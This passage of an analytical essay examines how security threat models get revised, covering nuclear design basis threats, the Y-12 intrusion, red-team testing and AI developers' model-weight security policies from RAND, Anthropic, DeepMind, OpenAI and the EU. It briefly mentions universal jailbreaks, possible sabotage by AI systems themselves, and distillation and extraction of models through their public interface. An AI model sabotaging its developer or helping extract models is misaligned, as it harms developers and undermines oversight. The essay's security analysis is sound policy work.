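The strikes are much weaker evidence of how quickly companies revise their assumptions. Help Net Security does not report how long the outages lasted or any change in operators' or regulators' assumptions. The clearest official reaction was in another industry, where the US Department of Homeland Security reportedly urged energy companies to increase security because of possible threats from Iran, according to Utility Dive. That alert is temporary and does not change the companies' threat models.

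### Which step took longest

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2017 | NRC staff tell the commissioners that they will evaluate drones |
| October 2019 | NRC publishes its finding and requires no defences against drones |
| Late 2019 | Nuclear industry begins work with the Department of Energy and the FAA on restricting flights |
| April 2022 | White House plan proposes wider legal powers against drones |
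| January 2024 | Reporting of suspicious drones becomes compulsory for nuclear operators |
| May 2026 | FAA proposes restricted zones for sixteen sectors |
| 1 July 2026 | Interim rule lets trained state and local police act against drones |

Of the steps with public dates, giving someone the authority to act took the longest. The NRC took about two years to study drones and reach a view. The wider legal powers took 50 months from the White House plan to the interim rule, and the effort to restrict flights over nuclear plants had been under way for more than six years when the FAA made its proposal. At the weapons sites, the NNSA has both the legal power and the equipment, which suggests that a lack of equipment was not the main obstacle. But its sites also have federal money and a higher priority, which civilian plants and electricity companies may lack.

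Installation may prove slower. It has barely begun at most civilian sites because police forces first need training, certification and equipment, so the last part of the revision delay cannot yet be measured.

It is harder to judge whether the NRC recognised the threat in time. It saw early that drones deserved study but concluded that the design basis threat (DBT) did not need to change. If that conclusion is still correct, existing reactors have lost little from the long wait for legal powers. If newer drones have made it wrong, the DBT for those reactors has been out of date since such drones became available, and the officials responsible have not yet publicly acknowledged this.

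## How can an operator find out that an assumption no longer holds?

An operator can keep its own list of the assumptions behind its security plan, decide in advance what would show that each one has failed, and test the plan with mock attacks. It does not have to wait for a regulator to acknowledge that a threat statement is out of date.

### Assumption-based planning

*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a well-documented method for keeping such a list. RAND developed it over four years for the US Army, whose planners had been projecting current trends into a single likely future. That projection became a poor guide when the Soviet Union collapsed. The method improves an existing plan rather than producing a new one, so an operator could apply it to a security plan that its regulator has already approved. The method has five steps.

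Planners begin by listing the important assumptions. An assumption is an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's plans or current operations. The definition deliberately applies whether or not the assertion is true, so nobody can keep an item off the list by calling it a fact. An assumption is important if the organisation would have to change its plans significantly if the assumption proved false. Dewar (2002) calls these assumptions "load-bearing" in *Assumption-based planning*. For example, the Army's assumption that its long-range weapons would work was important, but its assumption that it would fight alongside allies was not, because its plans would have been the same if it had fought alone.

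Many important assumptions are unwritten. When the RAND team read a draft of Army doctrine and interviewed its drafters, it found 23 assumptions, eight of which the documents never stated. Planners can find unwritten assumptions by asking what would have to be true for each choice in the plan to be right. A site that checks employees' criminal records only when it hires them has assumed that people who were honest when hired will stay honest. If the authority has recorded its reasons for leaving out certain attackers, those reasons belong on the list of assumptions too.

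Planners next look for vulnerable assumptions, those that a plausible event could make false within the period the plan covers. The event need not be probable. Dewar and colleagues suggest that outsiders may be better at this step than people who know the organisation well. The team asked experts to imagine waking after 30 years asleep, to free them from current trends. Each expert could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before advising the Army on its role, and the questions revealed which changes the experts thought possible. Sixteen people started the exercise and 14 finished its three rounds. The team then matched the possible changes to the assumptions they would break and studied four of these pairs in detail.

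The third step is to set signposts. A signpost is an event or threshold that shows an assumption is becoming more or less vulnerable, and it should be hard to misread or fake. The oil company Shell once considered building an expensive gas platform that would pay off only if gas prices stayed high. Its planners saw that prices could fall if political change in the Soviet Union opened European markets to more Soviet gas, so they identified the politicians and economists who might lead such a change, including Mikhail Gorbachev. Good signposts are not always available. A workshop of Army planners could not find any single event that would show the Army was losing its leading role in keeping world order.

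The last two steps produce shaping actions, which try to control whether the assumption fails, and hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case it does. Dewar and colleagues use the example of a picnic that depends on dry weather. The hosts can't stop the rain, so they have no shaping action, but they can hedge by moving the barbecue under the eaves before anyone arrives.

Planners can't take every action at once. An action can wait if a warning is likely to come early enough for them to complete it, or if they can do it quickly after the assumption has failed. Otherwise the organisation should consider starting now. For example, if a signpost would give a site 12 months' warning of a stronger attacker and a new barrier takes 36 months to build, the site would be exposed for two years if it waited for the signpost. Most Department of Energy sites expected to need years to meet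 a new design basis threat (DBT), so few signposts would give them enough warning for their larger projects.

There is little evidence that the method improves plans. Dewar and colleagues concede that no short-term test can prove that a planning method works, and that even following one plan over time would not show this without a rival plan for comparison. They consider the method a success because Army planners found it useful, but they are judging a method they developed. The case for using it in security planning rests on the logic of its steps.

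### A worked example: "insiders act alone"

A hypothetical plant that holds enriched uranium applies the two-person rule in its store, has a second employee test each alarm after maintenance, and has a supervisor review the access log every week. These measures all rely on the second person being honest. If two employees collude, the measures may appear to be followed without protecting anything. The assumption that insiders act alone is important in Dewar's sense, because the plant would have to redesign its protection if the assumption were false.

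The assumption that insiders act alone is also open to doubt. The Software Engineering Institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019) summarises more than 1,000 American cases of fraud, sabotage, theft of intellectual property and misuse. In these cases, 128 insiders (11.5 per cent) had worked with at least one other insider, and 238 (21.3 per cent) with an outsider. The rate of collusion depends heavily on the industry. The Institute testified to Congress that a third of malicious insiders in financial services had recruited other insiders.

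None of these figures applies directly to a uranium store. The 2019 figures come mainly from federal criminal courts and include only people who were caught and prosecuted. Conspirators might be easier to catch because one can inform on the others, or harder because they can cover for each other. Even so, the figures show that cooperation between insiders is common enough to plan for. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, by Bunn and Sagan, reports that insiders carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known.

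The plant's entry for this assumption might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | An insider at this plant has no help from another insider |
| Owner | Head of personnel security, who can change rosters and order extra checks |
| Measures that rest on it | Two-person rule; second-person alarm tests; supervisor's review of the access log |
| Period covered | Five years |
| Evidence at last review | No known case at this plant; about one in nine insiders in American criminal cases had inside help |
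| Signposts | Staff at a comparable site cooperate in a theft; two partners sign for a check that neither made; outsiders approach more than one employee; the state changes the insider entry in its threat statement |
| Shaping actions | Change partners at random; give staff a confidential way to report approaches |
| Hedging actions now | Surprise stock checks by a team from another department; a written plan for adding a third person to each entry |
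| Review date | Every 12 months, and within a week of any signpost |
| If the assumption fails | Start the third-person rule the same day, stop non-urgent entries, check all stock and tell the regulator |

The owner must have the power to act on the entry. The owner also needs help watching the signposts, since the police or the regulator will probably be the first to hear of a theft at another site. Dewar and colleagues make the same point about the Army, whose intelligence staff were often better placed than its doctrine writers to watch foreign technology.

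Some of these signposts have more than one possible cause. Two partners who sign for a check that neither carried out may be conspiring, or they may be tired and trust each other too much. The owner can change the roster without knowing which, because in both cases the second person is no longer acting as an independent check.

Conspirators also try to hide, so the plant might get no warning before material goes missing. Under the timing rule, it should therefore start some protection now, such as surprise stock checks, which are fairly cheap and do not depend on the honesty of the two people in the store. A permanent third person would cost much more, so for now the plant only writes the procedure and trains the staff, which would let it add that person quickly.

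If the assumption fails, the emergency measures give the plant time to redesign its protection so that no two close colleagues control an entire process. If the state's DBT also assumes that insiders act alone, the plant's report to the regulator can trigger a review, and the authority has to decide whether other sites need the same change.

### Force-on-force exercises

A register contains only what people thought to write down, so operators also test their plans. The simplest test is a vulnerability assessment, which analysts usually carry out on paper or with a model of the site. A force-on-force exercise tests the plans with people in the field.

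The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, sent on 16 June 2026, describes how these exercises worked in 2025. Inspectors toured the site, studied its defensive strategy and played out attacks on a mock-up. They then wrote scenarios aimed at possible weaknesses, with advice from serving members of US Special Operations Command. A mock attack force with the characteristics of the DBT tried to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel pool. One guard force defended the site with simulated weapons while another protected it against any real attack.

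The NRC inspected 17 power plants and one Category I fuel plant in this way in 2025 and planned two exercises at each. It cancelled two exercises because of bad weather and a third because of a lapse in federal funding. It rated 30 of the remaining 33 effective, one marginal and two ineffective. In a marginal exercise, the attackers destroy some of the equipment they are targeting, but the guards stop them from destroying all of it. The NRC recorded eight ineffective exercises between 2018 and 2025, with no more than two in any year.

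These results suggest that most sites can beat the attackers in the scenarios they face. But the NRC classed all eight ineffective exercises as findings of "very low" security significance, so the public can't tell whether a failure came from a guard's mistake or a deep flaw in the site's strategy. NRC staff also argue that simulated weapons and pauses can distort an exercise's result, so a site may lose when it would have stopped a real attack, or the reverse.

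Future exercises may test less of the DBT, although US law requires them to simulate it "to the maximum extent practicable". In the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), staff plan a scoring system that would cap the number of DBT attributes in a scenario. The NRC also intends to stop running exercises itself after the 2026–2028 cycle and instead observe a single one run by the licensee. Its proposed rule would halve the number of tactical drills. Licensees know their sites well and might try conditions that inspectors would not think of. But they also have an interest in passing, so the value of the new exercises will depend on how closely the NRC checks the scenarios.

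### Red teams and intelligence-led tests

Red teams are groups that an organisation authorises to attack it as a real adversary would, often with more freedom than the mock force in a scripted exercise. Banks and other financial institutions in Europe use a formal version of red teaming to test their defences against cyber-attacks, under the TIBER-EU framework that the European Central Bank published in 2018.

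A TIBER-EU test begins with a specialist intelligence provider studying which groups might attack the bank and how they work. A red team turns the findings into scenarios and then, usually over several months, tries to reach agreed targets in the bank's live systems. Only a small control group inside the bank knows about the test, so the staff who watch the network respond as they would to a real intrusion. Afterwards the red team and the defenders review the events together. Since 2025 an EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, has required selected financial institutions to undergo such intelligence-led tests, normally at least every three years.

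This design avoids two problems with force-on-force exercises, because the defenders do not know that an attack is coming and each test uses a new description of the attackers, whereas a DBT may be years old. But supervisors and banks keep the results of individual tests confidential, so outsiders cannot count successes and failures as they can for American nuclear plants.

A force-on-force exercise cannot reveal what the design basis threat (DBT) omits. TIBER-EU reduces this problem by using current intelligence, but does not remove it, because the intelligence provider mostly describes groups that someone has already noticed. European rules partly address this by letting testers base one scenario on a forward-looking threat that may be fictional.

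After the graded exercise, a nuclear operator could similarly run an ungraded one in which the attackers have one ability that the DBT does not include. A defeat would not prove the DBT wrong, since real attackers may not have that ability, but it would show how much the defence depends on attackers lacking it. If such a small change causes the defence to collapse, the operator has found a load-bearing assumption and should set signposts for it.

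### The intrusion at Y-12

Unscripted events provide some of the best evidence about a security plan. The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, is a Department of Energy site that processes and stores uranium for American nuclear weapons. It planned to spend about $150 million on security in 2012 and had a reputation as one of the most secure sites in the country. Early on 28 July 2012, three peace activists cut through three fences, reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium, defaced it and beat on its wall with a hammer.

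According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), the alarms sounded but the response failed. Supervisors did not send an officer promptly. The first officer to arrive noticed the intruders only when they walked up to his patrol car and surrendered, and he then let them move around and take things out of their bags. Inside the building, one officer missed the intruders on a camera image that showed them, and another silenced an alarm without looking outside. Officers who heard the hammering took it for maintenance work. They told investigators that workers often arrived unannounced in the dark, although plant officials said there was an approval process for such work.

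The equipment was in poor condition too. A fixed camera covering the area had been broken for about six months. Y-12 ranked its cameras as "security significant", which allowed it to delay repairs, while Pantex, a similar weapons plant in Texas, ranked its own as "critical". Staff tested whether a device was sending a signal, but not whether all its functions worked. Managers relied on compensatory measures, such as sending an officer to look whenever an alarm sounded in an area with a broken camera.

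Earlier evaluations had not revealed this. The federal site office had sent headquarters favourable quarterly reports since at least 2010, but it based them on the contractors' self-assessments. In May 2012, two months before the intrusion, the department's own assessors concluded that the systems gave a high probability of detecting intruders. They may have been right, since the alarms did go off in July, but they had examined only the alarm system. The failures came afterwards, when people had to interpret the alarms and act on them.

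The main faults were in maintenance and culture, and the inspector general described unjustified confidence that may have led to complacency. The public inquiry did not attribute the failure to the threat model, though the details of the DBT are secret. The site had fences, alarms and cameras to detect people on foot, so the plan covered this kind of approach. The intruders were unarmed and surrendered as soon as an officer arrived, so planning for a stronger attacker probably would not have improved the response.

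The assumptions that failed at Y-12 concerned the defence. Managers assumed that an officer could stand in for a camera, that the contractors' reports were accurate, and that people making noise beside the building had permission to be there. Dewar's definition covers these as well as assumptions about attackers. A register could have listed the assumption "the cameras on this fence work", with any outage longer than 24 hours as its signpost. That assumption would have failed about six months before the intrusion.

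A register alone might not have been enough, however, because Y-12 already had a signpost but no owner with the authority to act on it. Contractor and federal officials there received a daily list of broken equipment, but nobody assessed what the faults meant in combination. Federal officials told investigators that they could not make the contractor carry out repairs as long as compensatory measures were in place.

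The site's design may also have had a weakness. During construction, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) dropped a planned barrier that would have slowed intruders near the building. One official defended the decision on the grounds that the building was strong, while others attributed it to the budget. If the first explanation is right, the planners may have focused on attackers who wanted the uranium and given less thought to people who could embarrass the government by reaching the wall.

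A test can lose its value if it leaks beforehand, as happened with a planned inspection after the breach. According to Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012), an inspector found a copy of a test for the guards in a patrol vehicle the day before they were due to take it. The test and its answers had reached many employees, including captains and lieutenants. Investigators found no evidence of intent to cheat but doubted the credibility of the contractors who denied it. The DOE Office of Inspector General reported that the inspectors stopped testing and rewrote the test. In January 2004 the same office had confirmed that two guards had seen computer simulations of four test scenarios in advance, and it had received information about similar problems at Oak Ridge going back to the mid-1980s.

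Good scores from compromised tests mislead managers about their guards and remove one of the few chances to notice a bad assumption. The 2012 leak is also relevant to the worked example because many employees undermined a check together without any proven plot. The assumption that insiders act alone can fail when employees cooperate for convenience as well as when they conspire.

### Catalogues of attacker behaviour

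Exercises every three years and rare unscripted events leave long gaps in which an assumption can go out of date. Cyber defenders can fill some of these gaps with ATT&CK, a public catalogue maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. It lists techniques that attackers use against computer systems and sorts them by purpose, such as gaining first access or stealing data. Many entries name the groups known to have used the technique and suggest ways to detect or prevent it.

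MITRE numbers each version of ATT&CK and usually publishes a new one, with a list of changes, about twice a year. An operator that has checked its defences against one version can then look only at the additions in the next and ask whether its staff would notice each one. This takes far less work than a full review of a threat statement and can be done between reviews. MITRE would normally release about six versions between routine revisions of the British DBT.

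Unlike a DBT, the catalogue does not specify which attackers an operator must be able to defeat, and it contains little on guards, fences or explosives. Frequent updates shorten the time needed to recognise a change but not the time needed to install a defence against it. Some operators may also treat the catalogue as a checklist and count the techniques they can detect, even though a few techniques may matter far more than the rest at their site.

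A more basic problem is that MITRE relies mainly on reports of techniques that real attackers have used. Attacks that no victim has discovered, or that victims have kept secret, will be missing. Groups that attack well-monitored companies are likely to be better represented than groups whose victims have few means of noticing them. MITRE's test is narrower than the NRC's and much narrower than the IAEA's.

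ATT&CK's bias toward reported attacks keeps operators from spending money on imaginary ones. Assumption-based planning can cover part of what the catalogue misses, because it treats an assumption as vulnerable if it could plausibly fail. An operator could use each new version of ATT&CK as a source of signposts for the cyber entries in its register, and add a few entries for attacks that nobody has yet reported. It can hedge against those attacks at low cost, for instance by keeping a tested way to disconnect its most sensitive systems from the network.

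## Which attackers do AI developers plan against when protecting model weights?

AI developers write their own threat models, without a design basis threat (DBT) from the state. RAND considered this a problem because one security team's unusual view of its attackers can have consequences far beyond the company. RAND (2024) published a scale of attackers who might want model weights, and a matching scale of protection, to give developers and governments a common vocabulary. Developers have since used that vocabulary in their own policies, which lets readers compare the attackers they name with the ones they leave out.

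### RAND's five kinds of attacker

RAND classifies attacks by operational capacity, meaning the money, skill, people, infrastructure and existing access behind them. It defines five categories, OC1 to OC5, and each includes the capacities of those below it. A Security Level is the protection needed against the category with the same number.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples | Independent layers of security |
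|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks | None specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts (OC2) | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority targets | None specified |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Criminal groups, terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Two |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber institutions (OC4) | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | Four |
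| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions (OC5) | The few operations that the strongest states put first | Eight |

RAND says that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attackers it is meant to stop. It is more cautious about SL5, the highest level, saying only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them.

Each level of the scale resembles a possible design basis threat (DBT), but RAND does not tell a company which level to choose. In nuclear security, the authority that writes the DBT makes that choice for the operator.

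RAND's single scale for all attackers puts the employee with a grudge and the criminal gang together in OC3, although they need partly different defences. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a similar investment, and its SL3 measures cover both. For each type of attack, it also scored a category by its most capable member. The resulting OC3 attacker has the employee's access and the gang's tools, which is close to the composite attacker that the IAEA rejects. At SL3, combining them errs on the side of safety.

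### How RAND gathered the attack routes

RAND listed 38 routes to the weights in nine groups, ranging from software flaws and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It drew on published work and on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government security specialists. A route qualified if there was evidence that someone had used it successfully against a real system, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several of them testified to real cases that were not public. The last two criteria admit more routes than MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue does, although readers cannot check the unpublished cases.

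The experts then scored how feasible each route was for each category, from 1 to 5. They assumed the target was an average technology company with only basic protection. If a route scored above 1 for a category, RAND placed the defence against it at the matching Security Level or lower. Eight routes scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and above 1 for OC4 or OC5, so a company that plans only against criminals and insiders may never have considered them.

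The scores are for a single operation, and the chance that at least one succeeds rises with repeated attempts. If, to use invented figures, one operation has a 10 per cent chance of success and attackers make 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. This matters most for OC4, since RAND describes its members as able to run such operations more than 100 times a year.

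Experts agreed fairly well about weaker attackers but much less about states. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The upper half of the scale averages these opposing views, and RAND gave reasons to suspect that the averages understate the danger. National security experts said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they know about never become public. Planners also tend to estimate the cost of an attack as if the attacker had to develop every tool from scratch, when a state can reuse tools it already has.

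RAND assumed a foreign state working in secret and mostly set aside attacks by the government of the country where a company operates. It warned that companies would find protection much harder in countries whose intelligence services use state power against targets on their own soil.

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought that achieving it would probably take help from the national security community. It said some of the work "may require years" but did not say how many. It advised companies that may have to climb several levels quickly to start the slowest measures early, alongside the easier ones. Designs for SL5 facilities have developed since then, but a developer that waits for proof of a top-priority state operation before starting would face a revision delay of years.

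### The attackers Anthropic left out

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has the most useful public record of revisions because it publishes a change log and old versions of its policy. It introduced the policy in September 2023 as a public commitment on catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2023) and had issued nine versions by July 2026.

The policy originally tied protection to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that get stricter as models become more capable. ASL-2 was meant to stop most opportunistic attackers. A model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons would need ASL-3.

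The March 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required ASL-3 security to withstand attackers including hacktivists, organised criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and the company's own employees. It covered state programmes only if they used "broad-based and non-targeted techniques". It excluded "state-sponsored programs that specifically target us", along with about ten non-state groups that have resources like a state's and can develop novel attacks.

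Anthropic justified these exclusions by saying it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase those attackers' ability to do harm. A state that can already build a biological weapon gains little from a model that helps beginners. This reasoning is close to the written justification the IAEA asks for, and it depends on a claim the company can test.

However, the argument covers only the attacker's own use of the model. A state might steal weights to catch up in AI, or lose its copy to someone less capable, and either could happen regardless of how much the model helps its weapons programme.

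The March 2025 version also contained a kind of review trigger. Anthropic expected to need ASL-4, which would protect against theft by states, if a model could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. The IAEA similarly asks for a review when a change at a site alters the possible consequences of an attack. Anthropic published no equivalent trigger for a change in the attackers, such as evidence that a state had begun to target AI companies. But it required itself to plan how it would revise the threat model and to re-approve its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year.

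### The insider change of May 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), effective 14 May, promised controls against "basic insider risk" and excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". The March version had promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

Under the new definitions, a basic insider has no access to the systems that process model weights, while a sophisticated insider has lasting access or can request temporary access. An employee can therefore count as sophisticated without any special skill, and the exclusion of sophisticated insiders covers the people best placed to take the weights.

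Anthropic narrowed the standard shortly before claiming to meet it, and called the change a "minor revision" on its website. In the same month, it announced in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had put the ASL-3 standards into effect with the release of Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic gives two reasons in the change log. The weapons risk at this level depends on many people getting an unguarded model, which Anthropic thought was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's safeguards on almost any request. Anthropic also said that relatively few employees would be capable of theft, so they did not significantly affect the level of risk. At the other threshold that required ASL-3, which concerned models able to automate junior research work, it was more worried about sabotage by the AI systems themselves.

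A small number of employees does not necessarily mean little risk, because one thief who publishes the weights can give a model without safeguards to everyone who downloads them. RAND counted one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. These were Meta's LLaMA in 2023, which the company had shared with outside researchers, and a Mistral model in early 2024, whose leak Mistral's chief executive blamed on an employee of an early customer. Both leaks came through someone with permission to hold the weights.

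Anthropic's position has some merit. A jailbreak needs no accomplice, while an employee who publishes the weights risks prison. The weights of the largest models also fill terabytes and need specialised computers, so most people who downloaded them could not run them. RAND, however, considered it entirely feasible for a thief with the weights to misuse a model, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The disagreement is over how many people could get enough computing power.

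Anthropic narrowed its promise because it changed its view of how much the attack mattered, while its view of the attackers stayed the same. Neither of its reasons was a finding about employees, such as that they had become more trustworthy or that spies had stopped recruiting them.

The change also put the standard below RAND's SL3 on this point, since reducing the risk from insiders is a key goal of SL3. Concern about insiders was one of the few things on which RAND's experts generally agreed, but they disagreed about the remedy. Some said weights could not be secure unless a company cut the number of people authorised to access them to perhaps the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

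A company can still have defences against attackers that its security standard excludes. In October 2024 Anthropic described plans to end lasting high-privilege access to the weights, grant temporary access only after a colleague's approval, and plant fake weights as traps. Such controls also make theft harder for the insiders whom the standard leaves out. But Anthropic described the plans as non-binding, and since May 2025 the standard has not required the company to show that the controls would stop a trusted employee.

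### What version 3 altered

Before 2026, Anthropic's policy was to hold back a model that crossed a capability threshold until the matching safeguards were in place. At the highest threshold for automating AI research, those safeguards included security against theft by states. Version 3 of the policy, effective on 24 February 2026, separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry.

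Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists protection against the strongest attackers among its industry-wide recommendations. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. For its own models of this kind, Anthropic plans protection at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider range of uses. The company says it cannot "unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to the industry-wide recommendations.

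Anthropic's stated reason is that if one careful developer stops to build defences while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace and the careful one will lose its influence. Anthropic also said it had always expected some later safeguards, such as robustness against misuse by states, to be "difficult or impossible" for one company to achieve alone. It had hoped that governments would be coordinating by the time those safeguards were needed.

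The company kept some conditional promises to delay a highly capable model. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors close to having one have strong safety measures that the company has not yet matched. Both conditions require it to know a good deal about its rivals.

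Version 3 narrowed Anthropic's firm commitment, but Anthropic did not justify this by lowering its estimate of the attackers. The threat it described grew. In the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it began to publish with this version, Anthropic said that it might one day be a target of "the world's best-resourced attackers". It has since started two research projects on unusual ways to stop them, and it aims to complete most of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. For AI systems that could automate the work of top research teams, the industry-wide recommendations cover insiders with maximum access, including the chief executive. The 2025 standard excluded these insiders.

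Under the recommendations, developers should match their security to the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. Unusually, members of such a regime need not treat each other as threats to their weights, on the reasoning that a thief who must follow the same safety rules would do less harm with a stolen model. This exception would be only as reliable as the checks on whether members obey the rules, and it would have to end when a member left.

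| Version | Change to the attackers covered | Reason given | Threat reassessed or promise narrowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | ASL-2 no longer covers copying through the interface or large-scale attacks; ASL-3 lists attackers in and out of scope | Models at ASL-2 were not yet dangerous enough | Promise narrowed at ASL-2, because of lower consequences |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for models that help state weapons programmes, expected to need ASL-4 | Some capabilities need more than ASL-3 | Consequences reassessed, promise widened |
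| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 excludes insiders with access to weight systems and all state-compromised insiders | Jailbreaks likelier than theft; few capable employees | Promise narrowed |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Protection against states becomes a recommendation to the industry | One company cannot secure the result alone | Promise narrowed while the stated threat grew |

Outside opinion on version 3 was mixed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, concluded that being honest about constraints is better than making commitments a company will not keep. It also raised the concern that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. The blogger thezvi was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and read the new text as leaving almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models.

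Version 3 improved the review timetable by requiring Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, more often than the annual reviews of the NRC and the British government. Each report must set out the company's threat models, its defences and any departure from the practices it previously described. External review of these reports is required only in some cases, so Anthropic still largely assesses itself.

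### Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the European Union

Google DeepMind used RAND's levels directly in the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended security comparable to SL2 for models that could seriously help with mass-casualty weapons or cyber-attacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it fully. This approach doesn't separately list which attackers are excluded, but choosing a level implies it. RAND's threat model for SL2 leaves out insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks at that level. A developer that adopts SL2 for a model useful to weapon-makers is therefore not planning against disgruntled employees, perhaps without having discussed this publicly.

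OpenAI took a third approach in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. It described its security standard mainly through types of control, such as access management and independent audits, and did not publish a list of attackers outside the standard. Outsiders can't see whether the company has wrongly excluded an attacker, so it is hard to criticize the standard on that point. It is also hard to revise the standard publicly when the threat changes, because there is no stated assumption to correct.

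The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires developers that sign it to define a "Security Goal" naming the attackers their defences are meant to stop. The goal must cover insiders, non-state outside attackers and any other attackers the developer expects, given what its models can do now and will be able to do.

The Code therefore requires developers to plan against insiders, but whether they plan against states depends on which attackers they expect. Anthropic's 2025 ASL-3 list named both employees and outside criminals, but a goal that covers all insiders is broader than one that covers only insiders without access to the weights. The Code also exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download, which is sensible because a thief would gain little. A model can become exempt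 when another company releases a stronger model with downloadable weights, even if attackers and defences haven't changed. Signatories write their own security goals, so they must state which attackers they plan against, but their answers can differ.

### Knowledge in people's heads

These threat models all focus on weights, which a company can keep on a few guarded servers. RAND left the other secrets of AI development out of its 2024 scheme partly because they are harder to guard. A model's architecture, for example, is small enough for an engineer to remember, and many people need to know it.

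Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extended the RAND scheme to cover this gap. An algorithmic insight is a technique or design know-how that materially improves an AI system. They report that between 2012 and 2023 such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. On that trend, a competitor that stole two years' worth of insights could do the same work with roughly an eighth of the computing power.

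The study identified 44 attack routes and defined five levels of protection against the same five categories of attacker. Its participants rated routes that work through people as highly feasible for every category, including amateurs. The strongest attackers have routes to weights that weaker ones lack, but insights can leak through a careless conversation at a conference. Planning only against weak attackers therefore saves much less for insights than for weights.

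The main defence is compartmentalisation, which limits how many people know the whole of a technique. This slows research by restricting what researchers can discuss. At the top two levels the authors expect measures such as government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel, some of which companies may be unable to adopt without government help. They do not say which insights need that level of protection, and they accept that a company might reasonably aim for SL4 for its weights and only SL2 for its insights.

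The best-documented criminal case involving AI trade secrets is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer whom the US Justice Department charged in March 2024. Prosecutors said that between May 2022 and May 2023 he copied confidential files into a notes application on his work laptop, converted them into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The files concerned the chips and software that Google uses to run large AI workloads. Meanwhile he was building ties with technology companies in China, one of which he founded. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

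According to the indictment, Google found the uploads at the end of December 2023, about eight months after the last one. It searched his network history after learning that he had presented himself in Beijing as the head of a start-up. Any revision of assumptions could begin only after that discovery.

The charges concerned trade secrets and did not involve the theft of a trained model, so a threat model limited to weights would not have covered the case. The case also shows how hard it is to classify insiders in advance. Ding was an ordinary employee with his own business plan, yet the jury found that he intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. A company that defends against ordinary insiders but excludes "state-compromised" ones would have had to know which kind he was before he began copying. One prosecution is little evidence of how common such thefts are.

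### Copying through the interface

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, the competitor sends the model many questions through its public interface and trains another model on the answers. This still takes computing power and skill, and the copy will usually be weaker, but the competitor doesn't have to break in and may look like an ordinary customer.

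RAND included distillation among its 38 routes, along with model extraction, which tries to reconstruct the model itself from its responses. RAND's SL3 measures include limits on how much anyone can use the model with one set of credentials. The experts agreed that the feasibility of AI-specific attacks was highly uncertain, and RAND called for more research.

Anthropic also covered distillation at first. In October 2024 it dropped the commitment from ASL-2, saying that models at that level had not reached dangerous capabilities but that distillation remained a concern for more capable ones. Its 2025 ASL-3 security standard covered attempts to steal weights but set no separate requirement on distillation, even though the reason given for the ASL-2 change no longer applied. The company may have addressed distillation elsewhere, for instance by monitoring customers.

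Developers have since complained of this kind of copying. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a competing model on the outputs of OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. No court has tested these claims, and both accusers have a commercial interest in the outcome. The claims are still evidence that this kind of copying happens on a large scale, which was an open question in 2024.

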